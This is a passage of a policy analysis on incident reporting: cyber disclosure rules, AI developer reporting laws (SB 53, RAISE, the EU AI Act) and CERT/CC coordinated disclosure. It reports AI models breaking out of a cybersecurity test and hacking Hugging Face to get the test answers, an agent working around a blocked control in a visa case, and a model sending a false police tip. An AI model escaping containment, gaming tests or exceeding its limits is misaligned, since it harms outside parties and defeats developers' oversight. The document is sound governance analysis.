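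Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a company rarely knows the cost of an attack in its first week. Some is deliberate, since the SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response. Investors mostly need to know how much an attack will cost, so even a good filing may be useless to another company's security team. Companies also have a tactical reason to file early and say little, because doing so protects them from accusations of lateness and gives shareholders' lawyers little to quote.

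Vague disclosures can still cost a company money. In October 2024 the SEC announced that the technology company Unisys would pay $4 million over earlier statements that described cyber risks as hypothetical when the company knew of two intrusions.

The easiest way to tell caution from evasion is to compare an organisation's first report with its last. An organisation that was still investigating will add facts as it learns them. If the last report adds nothing, or adds only facts that were in the organisation's logs on the first day, the organisation was probably holding back. A centre for AI incidents would need this check, since few of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger fully explained the root cause.

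### Fifty-two federal requirements

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 52 federal cyber reporting requirements were in effect or proposed, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a law firm's alert. IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023) breaks these down into 45 active requirements at 22 agencies and seven proposed ones.

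The total overstates the burden on any one company, because a nuclear plant and a bank answer to different agencies. A better measure is how many reports a single attack requires, such as the four that the cloud company owed on one Thursday. Writing the third and fourth reports takes staff away from investigating the theft.

Federal News Network reported that the department recommended a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form. EU governments started with the form, agreeing on shared templates for NIS2 reports in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). A shared form saves typing, but while the definitions differ, a company's lawyers still have to work out separately whether each rule applies.

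Duplicate reports also distort the data, since reports from the cloud company's 400 business customers could be miscounted as 400 thefts. A centre can detect duplicates by asking each reporter which other authorities it has told and whether the incident began at a supplier, then looking for reports that name the same supplier.

### CISA's new form

CISA proposed significant changes to the questions on its incident form in October 2024, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), and released the new form 25 months later, on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the new form removes duplicate questions and should take about 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information. An organisation can file without signing in, and CISA still accepts reports by e-mail. These options avoid a mistake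 of Automated Indicator Sharing, which shut out small companies that could not produce data in its format.

The main change is a shared vocabulary. Suppose a hospital reports that "someone got in at 3 a.m. as Dr Patel", and a water company reports "unauthorised VPN session, compromised credentials". Both describe an intruder using a real employee's login, but a search for one phrase would miss the other. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue gives such behaviour standard names. It sorts attackers' actions into tactics (what the attacker wants at that stage) and techniques (how they get it). Logging in with a real employee's password is a technique called "Valid Accounts". If both organisations use that name, an analyst can find both reports with one search.

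CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set* shows how this was meant to work. Reporters first say whether they saw the activity on office systems, industrial controls or mobile devices. They then pick techniques from the ATT&CK table, choose a broader category if the full table is too much, or state that they have none to report yet. Next they list any indicators, such as an internet address, and link each one to a technique if they can. The draft also let a company mark its report as satisfying certain other agencies' rules, including the Coast Guard's. For agencies not on the list, the company would have to check that they accepted the report for this purpose.

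Standard names for attack techniques narrow the search for related incidents, but a match does not prove that two incidents are related. If a gang always uses the same three techniques, and each appears independently in one incident in ten, about one unrelated incident in 1,000 would match all three by chance. That would be about 30 false matches among the 30,000 incidents that CISA triages in a year. An analyst can check 30 reports for a shared address in a day, but she could not check all 30,000.

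The vocabulary cannot supply facts that the victim never had. If many reporters choose "none to report yet" and never send an update, the form has become too hard for them or they have stopped caring. A useful measure would be the share of reports that analysts link to at least one other report. It is also unclear whether the form will have a role once CIRCIA makes reporting compulsory. Mascellino notes that CISA's announcement did not mention the law.

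ATT&CK describes the behaviour of adversaries, so it has no good term for what happened in the visa case. Under CISA's draft, Anthropic would have had to choose "human (or technology) errors" or "other" as the incident type and explain everything in free text. A centre for AI would need its own short list of failure types, with entries such as "took another route after a control blocked the task". Otherwise two developers could describe the same failure so differently that nobody would think to compare their reports.

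### Breach notices and identity theft

The best-known evidence that disclosure laws do some good comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). These laws require companies to tell people when their personal data has been lost or stolen. American states adopted them in different years, so the paper could use Federal Trade Commission data to compare identity theft in states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

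Suppose two states each have 1,000 cases of identity theft in one year, and then one passes a law. The next year that state has 1,052 cases and the other has 1,120. Without the law, the first state's cases would probably have risen to 1,120 as well, so the law seems to have prevented about 6% of them, even though cases rose. The study's regression, which has state and time fixed effects, makes this kind of comparison across all the states and years at once. The state effects remove lasting differences between states, such as one having more thieves, and the time effects remove changes that affect the whole country.

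*Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, describes a study that used data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that these laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. The explanation is that people who receive a notice take steps to protect themselves. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an earlier version of the study, with data to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. Both figures are modest, and the estimate deserves some caution because it tripled with two more years of data.

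The method may understate the effect. A national company that has to notify its customers in California may well notify everyone, which also helps people in the states used for comparison. A notice may also prompt victims to complain to the FTC about thefts they would otherwise have missed, which makes theft seem more common. But the method could also overstate the effect, because a state might pass a law just after an unusually bad year, when thefts might have fallen anyway.

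*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) calls the effectiveness of breach notification laws "far from settled" and quotes Telang, one of the original researchers, on how little evidence exists either way. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work*, Kesari uses identity theft reports going back to 2000 and staggered adoption synthetic control, which compares each state that passes a law with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier theft rates followed a similar path. Kesari also separates the laws by content, such as whether companies must tell a regulator and who can sue. Asking which kinds of law work seems better than asking whether notification works in general, since a letter that arrives six months late is unlikely to have the same effect as a prompt one.

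For a warning centre, the study is mostly relevant to the last two steps, in which people receive a warning and act on it. A bank customer who gets a notice can freeze her credit record. If an AI developer told a website's owner that the developer's agent had misused the site, the owner would need something equally simple to do. A centre could check whether recipients had acted by asking a sample of them, a month later, what they had changed.

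### Punishing and helping

Many of these failures happen because organisations fear what will follow a report. Sullivan kept the breach from an agency that could punish Uber. A centre without that power might have heard about the key in the code, and could have warned other companies to search their own code for keys. People who want to separate helpers from regulators use the same reasoning as PDD-63, which proposed a centre with no power to punish.

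The case for combining the two is that a body with no powers depends on goodwill, and Hive's victims showed little of it. Lenient enforcement does not guarantee reports either. The Commission's 2020 evaluation found that countries almost never applied penalties under the first NIS directive, yet Schmitz-Berndt describes low levels of reporting. Fear of fines cannot explain much of that. Few authorities systematically checked whether companies were complying, so companies may have seen no reason to report.

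The usual response is to have one body receive reports and offer help while another investigates and fines. Britain tried this in a September 2023 agreement between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The centre does not pass on what a company tells it without the company's consent, and the regulator agreed to consider reducing penalties for companies that engage with the centre. The prospect of a lower penalty is important because it gives companies a reason to call, whereas confidentiality only removes a reason not to.

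Separate channels solve only part of the problem. They can add to the duplication by requiring two reports about one attack. A court may still order the helper to hand over its files. It is also hard to convince a cautious lawyer that the channels are separate when both lead to the same minister. CAISI, for example, now receives developers' reports of control incidents, but it belongs to the department that restricted two of Anthropic's models.

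Companies that fear their reports will be used against them are likely to call about a "hypothetical" incident without naming themselves, have outside lawyers write their reports, and report less after a well-publicised fine. A centre that saw this happening could publish each year how many times regulators and prosecutors had asked for its files and how many files it had handed over. If it handed over none for several years, companies would have better reason to trust it than a promise could give them.

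## Reporting duties for AI developers

Developers of the largest AI models must already report incidents to some governments. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. Lawmakers based much of the design on cybersecurity rules but left out some of the parts that make reports useful to others.

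### What the AI rules took from cyber rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the governor, called for better monitoring of AI after release. Its precedents included CISA's work under CIRCIA and aviation schemes that grant limited immunity from enforcement to people who file reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the study in its findings, but the law's reporting section offers no such immunity.

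New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closer to CIRCIA. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models resembles NIS2, because developers submit a short first report, then updates, then a final report.

| Rule and who receives the report | Clock trigger | First report | Afterwards | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
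|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended report, optional | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass it to other governments | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE: an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Determination, or reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | Amended report, optional | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
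| AI Act, Article 73: the national market surveillance authority | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Investigation and repairs; the missing details if the first report was incomplete | The Act's general confidentiality rules | Fines under national law |
| EU code of practice: the European AI Office | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | The Act's general confidentiality rules | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

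The state laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models start at 10^25, though METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

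Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed most of the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review, so Article 73 will have little to apply to until then.

Few other governments have a rule of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, lists 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident report, and 78 cases in which a search for one found nothing. Britain and Australia each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on reporting serious incidents.

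### After the report arrives

The first report to California or New York needs only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An engineer could write that in an hour, so a 15-day deadline is generous. The developer may also be able to delay the start of the 15 days. If it finds that an agent has escaped from a test, a lawyer could argue that it has not discovered a "critical safety incident" until it decides that the escape meets the legal definition. New York's reasonable-belief trigger makes this argument harder.

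Under the state laws, the office that receives a report must review it and may send it to other parts of government. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. Neither reporting section requires the office to reply to the developer, warn other developers or tell the people an agent has harmed. By contrast, CIRCIA requires CISA to send out defensive measures, and NIS2 requires a reply. A report to California could therefore go no further than the first three links of the warning chain.

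The confidentiality rules keep reports away from journalists and rivals but not from prosecutors. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Unlike CIRCIA, neither reporting section stops the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

Other governments should copy two features of New York's system. Large developers must give the state three named contacts and keep them current, which would have helped the hospital whose warning went to a former employee's inbox. They also share the office's running costs, which spares it a yearly vote on funding but makes it dependent on a few companies.

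The penalties look too small to discourage silence. In the earlier example of an agent that did $2 million of damage, staying silent saved the developer $1.5 million on average. A $1 million penalty on discovery would reduce that saving only to $1.25 million. The EU's maximum fine of at least €15 million would make silence more expensive than reporting, but only if regulators imposed something near the maximum. In California and New York, the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows for California. Smaller developers of equally large models have the same duty to report but face no fine for failing to do so.

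### The definition that three states share

All three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack
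- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer would therefore not have to tell California about the theft of even the most capable model in the world unless somebody was hurt, and by then it might not know that its stolen model was involved. The 24-hour rule does not help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an escaped agent were about to switch off a hospital's ventilators, these laws would require the developer to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer.

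In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. Nobody was injured. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

Only the fourth category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena question each part of it. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or may have used every means available to finish the task. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company, so that part is probably met. It is hardest to argue that a break-in with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties. A developer would have to investigate all this before it knew whether it had to report, even though reports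 are meant to prompt investigation.

New York dropped a better definition of a reportable incident from its RAISE Act. An earlier text of the act, published by the New York State Senate, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to National Law Review, these included the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the threshold for critical harm was very high, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the earlier text did not require the harm to happen. The failure of a barrier between two hacking models and the internet would have had a good chance of qualifying.

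The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as bringing New York closer to California, including on key definitions. This spared companies from applying two definitions to one event, but New York adopted the narrower definition less than four months before the Hugging Face breach.

### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

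No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that they disclose incidents immediately, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing a promised reporting process.

A requirement to report "immediately" does not specify when the reporting period begins. Hoefer cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before the company knew, so a deadline running from detection would have shortened the wait by days at most.

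On 12 October Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and that the government would not rely on their own accounts. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk (2026) also reports that on 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the force, cited the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting.

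Clayton also said that the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations "patch their systems". The instruction rightly considers outsiders, whom the state laws ignore, but patching is a cyber remedy that doesn't apply to the visa form, which had no flaw to fix.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with model control and accountability as one of three subjects. She describes the charter as starting the task force's 120 days, which would make its recommendations due on 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if the period began with Trump's announcement.

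As of 4 December there was still no federal reporting rule. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The story mentions no duty to report incidents.

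Auditors with access to a developer's logs could still help with reporting by making the independent list of incidents that a centre needs to spot missing reports. It is not yet clear whether the government will see the auditors' findings.

### Reporting a safety claim that has failed

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an incident regime meant to catch problems before anyone is hurt. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

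Suppose the case includes the claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions. A university lecturer then watches one of her students do this with the model's help on a practice network. Nobody is harmed, and SB 53 would not require a report. Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to report this within a day of finding out, because the government had been relying on a claim that now looks false.

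Besides collecting reports, the agency could coordinate an emergency containment, get access to the model and its documentation to find the cause, and require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to improve their security. This last power would partly serve the purpose of a software patch, since a fix for one developer's failure could become a rule for the others within weeks. The agency would need to know, though, that the same fix suited different models.

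Ortega justifies each part by comparison with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that the worst accidents in these fields, and in AI, could kill thousands of people quickly. Ortega cites a 1975 estimate of up to 3,000 early deaths from a reactor accident, and a 1979 Soviet anthrax leak that killed 68 people. Ortega accepts that the AI systems of March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger, so the comparison depends on a forecast about future systems.

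Similar death tolls are a weak reason to apply nuclear or aviation reporting rules to AI. A regulator can take away a reactor operator's licence, and outsiders can examine the wreckage of a crashed aircraft, but AI developers need no such licence and the evidence is on their own servers. Ortega makes a more useful point about definitions, arguing that the rules in these older fields set clear criteria for an incident and also cover near-misses or early signs of harm. The AI laws do neither very well.

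The proposal's weak point is that developers would write the claims. A company that made only a few vague claims would have little to report, so the agency would have to reject thin cases before release. The word "weakens" could also cover too much. If every new jailbreak weakened a claim, a developer might owe several 24-hour reports a week, most of them about tricks already known in the field.

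According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends extending existing reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. These aims conflict, because plaintiffs can use a candid report against the company that wrote it. A developer may accept that risk when reporting a serious accident but not when reporting a near-miss that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

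An earlier paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), also includes near-misses, defining incidents as events that caused real-world harm or could have. It lists uses for reports beyond warnings, including testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risks. Insurers need the near-misses most, since they cannot price rare accidents from past accidents alone.

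### Near-misses, internal models and outsiders

The table compares the binding rules with the voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 and with Ortega's proposal. Some entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| | Near-misses | Models the developer uses only internally | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Only deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Only injuries, deaths or damage above $1 billion |
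| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | Yes, if serious |
| EU code of practice | No | Doubtful before release | Yes, if serious, including cybersecurity breaches |
| October practices (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an event counts without it |
| Ortega's proposal | Yes, if they weaken a claim | No | Yes, if it weakens a claim |

The American and European laws have nearly opposite gaps. The state laws cover internal models, and also require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. But their thresholds for harm are so high that few events will qualify. The EU code has more realistic thresholds. A serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report, so the code fits the Hugging Face incident much better. However, METR points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for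 research, development or prototyping before release. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, so whether the Act covers it is open to legal dispute.

Ortega's proposal has the same limit by design, since it covers harm from publicly released models. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. After July 2026, internal use looks like the more urgent concern. Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer's strongest models will usually be internal, sometimes running with fewer safeguards, so a rule that applies only from release would come too late.

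Probably none of the binding rules in the table would cover the visa applications, since the model did no serious harm and, as far as anyone has reported, did not deceive Anthropic. The October practices cover the case, but developers are not required to follow them.

None of the binding rules requires a developer to notify outsiders affected by its agent. A website owner whose forms an agent has misused would have to rely on the authority to pass on the news. GDPR, by contrast, requires a company to inform people directly when a breach puts them at high risk. A similar duty for AI developers would be simple to write and would force them to find out whom their agents had affected.

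Near-misses could go into the reports that large developers already send every three months. Simple counts by type would add perhaps a page. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports because such reports do not reward a company for rushing its assessments before a release. They also suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise some reports. But they criticise limits in some states on sharing internal-use reports with others, because a surprising finding is of little use if it stays in one state agency.

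### Do early laws freeze bad definitions?

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident yet, which gives companies a fair reason to object to compulsory reporting now. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' own group, argues that people conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and so risk building mechanisms too broad to act on. Slides hosted by NIST similarly advise governments to define reporting precisely and avoid deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

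The forum's members would have to file the reports, but the state laws support part of the objection. California fixed a definition in September 2025, before anyone had much experience of control incidents, and New York and Illinois copied it. The definition arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach in its first year, and three legislatures would have to act to correct it. Companies will also have built internal procedures around it, so some would resist a change even if they had disliked the original.

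But the definition is too narrow, which is not the mistake the forum warns about. Delay might not have improved the definition, because lawmakers learn which events matter by reading reports about them. Voluntary sharing has not given them that knowledge either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that details of how the forum's own sharing agreement works in practice were unclear.

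Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency the power to change by regulation which events must be reported. They expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them, and others to become more important. New York has taken a small step in this direction. Its office has rulemaking authority, and its annual report, first due from January 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law. The office probably could not widen the definition itself, because the legislature wrote it into the statute.

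Leaving definitions to an agency can delay reporting. Congress did so with CIRCIA, and nearly five years later no company has had to file a report under it. California put its definition in the law itself, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but hardly anything meets that definition.

A law could also start broad and narrow later, as a warning centre can. Arnold and Llerena note that light reporting requirements can cover more kinds of event, and that a brief notice can come first if a full report would interfere with repairs. For example, a law could require a five-line note within 72 hours whenever an agent acts outside its limits on someone else's system, and let the agency drop categories that prove useless. If that definition was wrong, developers would have written some unnecessary notes, whereas a wrong definition under SB 53 means the state may hear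 about a breach only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

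## Assessing reports and coordinating disclosure

Once a report arrives, someone has to check it, decide how urgent it is and work out whom to tell. Software security has an established routine for this, coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and the public hears after an agreed time. CERT/CC has done this work for more than 30 years, so an AI warning centre would probably start from its procedure.

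### One report, step by step

Suppose the hospital technician who found that anyone on the visitors' wi-fi could open patient charts writes to the software's manufacturer and gets no answer. Two weeks later, on 1 March, she fills in CERT/CC's online form.

An analyst checks the report and decides whether to take the case. CERT/CC turns away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are too busy. It is more likely to help when someone working alone would get stuck, and it looks for cases where the manufacturer has stopped replying, the flaw affects several companies or could do damage nationwide, or the reporter wants to stay anonymous. The technician's case qualifies because the manufacturer ignored her.

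The analyst then discovers that the fault is in a login component that the manufacturer bought from another company. That company also sold the component to the makers of a pharmacy system and a laboratory system, which the technician had no way of knowing. The analyst now has four companies to tell, because the component's maker has to write the fix and the other three have to build it into their own products.

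CERT/CC passes the details to the companies and sets a publication date. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. For the technician's report, that is 15 April. In its description of the process, however, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the manufacturer, so the date would be 18 April if the analyst took three days to check the report. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

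The wording of this rule has barely changed since CERT/CC (2000) announced it. CERT/CC argues for publishing even unfixed flaws because researchers who see no prospect of publication often release the details themselves to force the manufacturer to act. It also thinks 45 days is already tough for a large company, and that a shorter deadline would not help. The technician could still post her discovery online at any time, because CERT/CC controls only its own publications. The embargo therefore depends on everyone involved choosing to keep it.

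During the embargo, the component's maker writes a fix and gives it privately to the other three companies. If a company never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. It may also warn critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk, possibly including some hospitals.

Before publication, the flaw gets a number in the CVE catalogue, which nearly lost its funding in 2025. The component's maker normally issues the number if it is authorised to, and otherwise CERT/CC does. One or two weeks before publication, the companies and the technician receive a draft of the public notice, called a Vulnerability Note, and can comment on it.

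On 15 April CERT/CC publishes the note, naming the technician unless she prefers to stay anonymous. The companies usually publish their own notices at the same time. If a company thinks CERT/CC has exaggerated the problem, CERT/CC will also post that company's statement. The CVE record then goes into NIST's National Vulnerability Database.

### The VINCE platform

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* describes the website where it runs these cases. The older method relied more on CERT/CC to carry messages between the parties. In VINCE, everyone in a case posts to one shared discussion, so the laboratory company can ask the component's maker about the fix directly. Participants can also write privately to CERT/CC, but not to one another. CERT/CC says they can expect a reply to a private message within three days.

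Companies that join a case late can read everything posted before they arrived, which is convenient when several companies share a faulty component. AI developers might find this awkward, because any rival that joined later could see how to jailbreak their models. An AI centre could limit the shared discussion to symptoms and dates, and collect working jailbreaks privately.

### Ranking reports with SSVC

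A centre cannot coordinate every report, so CERT/CC ranks them with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* dates the method to 2019, and CISA made its own version with the Software Engineering Institute in 2020. The analyst answers a few questions with fixed choices, then looks up the combination of answers in a table, rather than giving each flaw a score.

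CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* gives coordinators a decision table with three outcomes: decline the case, track it without acting, or coordinate it. Suppose the login flaw turns out to let attackers in over the internet as well, and someone has already posted the details on a forum.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is a usable report already public? | Yes |
| Has the reporter contacted a supplier? | Yes |
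| Is the report credible? | Yes |
| How many suppliers are responsible for the fix? | Several |
| Are they responding? | Yes |
| How useful is the flaw to an attacker? | "Super effective": the attack can run automatically, and each system holds a lot of value |
| Could it affect public safety? | Significantly, because the laboratory system might fail |
| **Outcome** | **Coordinate** |

CERT/CC would decline the case if the flaw posed no real danger to safety, or if the attacker could not automate the attack because he had to sit in each hospital's waiting room to use the wi-fi. The flaw might still be serious, but its details are public and the suppliers are already working on a fix, so CERT/CC has less to add.

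A table like this is easy to check. When a report is already public, only eight of the 96 possible combinations of answers lead to coordination, all with several suppliers, a super effective attack and a significant effect on safety. The other answers make no difference, even the one about credibility. Under the table's rules, CERT/CC would coordinate a report that met those three conditions even if it did not believe the report, although the accompanying text says it declines such reports. The text seems the better guide, and anyone copying the table should correct it.

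CERT/CC accepts that two teams willing to take different risks may fill in the table differently and give the same flaw different rankings, as long as each records its choice and sticks to it.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known failure of coordinated disclosure involved Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in computer processors that let an attacker work out the contents of protected memory, including passwords and encryption keys. People sharing a cloud computer with strangers were particularly at risk.

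Researchers at Google and elsewhere discovered the flaws independently, and affected companies first learned of them in June 2017, according to SecurityWeek. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But outside experts noticed that operating system developers were preparing fixes for what looked like a critical processor flaw, and the companies moved the announcement up to 3 January.

The chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm and developers of operating systems were among those who knew about Meltdown and Spectre in advance. Senator John Thune said that the Chinese company Huawei had also known, CyberScoop reported. The US government's response team, US-CERT, had not. Reuters reported that Intel told the team on 3 January, after stories had begun to circulate online. Intel explained that no hackers had used the flaws and that it had told only companies that could help it protect users,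 according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

CERT/CC was also left out. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Manion (2018), its technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told a Senate committee that it "was not engaged in the coordination" before publication. Some of its staff may still have suspected something, because public information about the flaws had started to appear in November 2017.

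Many organisations spent the first days of January working out what the flaws were and whether their own systems were at risk. Some of the first fixes caused new problems. Intel's update made computers unstable, one from Microsoft stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting, and another mistakenly let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed these faults on the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, on a lack of time to prepare, so more notice would have prevented only some of them.

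Manion still called the process "reasonably successful", since fierce competitors had cooperated and large service providers had protected many users at once. Thune called the late and missing notices "a big mistake". The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter to CERT/CC in which he and Representative Greg Walden pointed out that some companies need time to test fixes before installing them. Both judgements seem fair, because the secrecy worked well for customers of companies inside the group but badly for everyone else.

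CERT/CC prefers to tell more people about a vulnerability before it is made public. The usual argument for telling fewer is that each extra person could leak, but Manion knew of only a few leaks from organisations CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Even the small group that handled Meltdown and Spectre could not keep them secret until the planned disclosure date.

Companies have a better reason to hesitate before telling governments, which are both their customers and their regulators. A company that sells worldwide and warns Washington has to decide whether to warn Beijing too. Microsoft offers qualifying governments five days' notice of flaws in its products. On the original schedule, that notice would have come on 4 January, a day after the news came out.

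Manion suggested disclosing flaws in three stages. The companies whose products contain the original flaw would hear first, followed by those that build on their products. In rare cases, major service providers, response teams and ISACs would hear shortly before the public. He also thought embargoes should be shorter when many parties are involved. CERT/CC's normal 45 days would have run out by mid-August 2017. CERT/CC would probably have granted an extension, because fully fixing most of the flaws required new chips, though perhaps not for almost five months.

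Manion called coordination between one researcher and one company "largely a solved problem", unlike coordination among many companies. MeriTalk reported that he expected more cases like Meltdown and Spectre because products increasingly share components. AI products similarly share models, and different models often have the same weaknesses.

### The institute's AI response team

The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, has an AI Security Incident Response Team. It works with CERT/CC, which has published notes on very different kinds of AI flaws. One, from 2024, concerned Keras, a popular software library for building AI models. A malicious model file could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. This was an ordinary software flaw, and users could protect themselves by updating to a newer version. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that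 worked on chatbots from several competing companies, and users had no newer version to install.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had already argued that the disclosure process used in computer security needed adapting for AI, where people reported harms in a largely ad hoc way. At a 2024 workshop, researchers called for standard reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. One result is FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws.

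### What FLARE-AI changes

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws, run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. They found that many AI researchers did not know where to report, and that the forms asked for very different things; one had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous. Most asked which model was at fault, but not which version or whether the reporter had used it through a website, an app or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and one Google form asked whether the flaw was already public, which people who handle reports consider critical for deciding what to do first.

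People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site shows them where to take the report instead of accepting it, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30.

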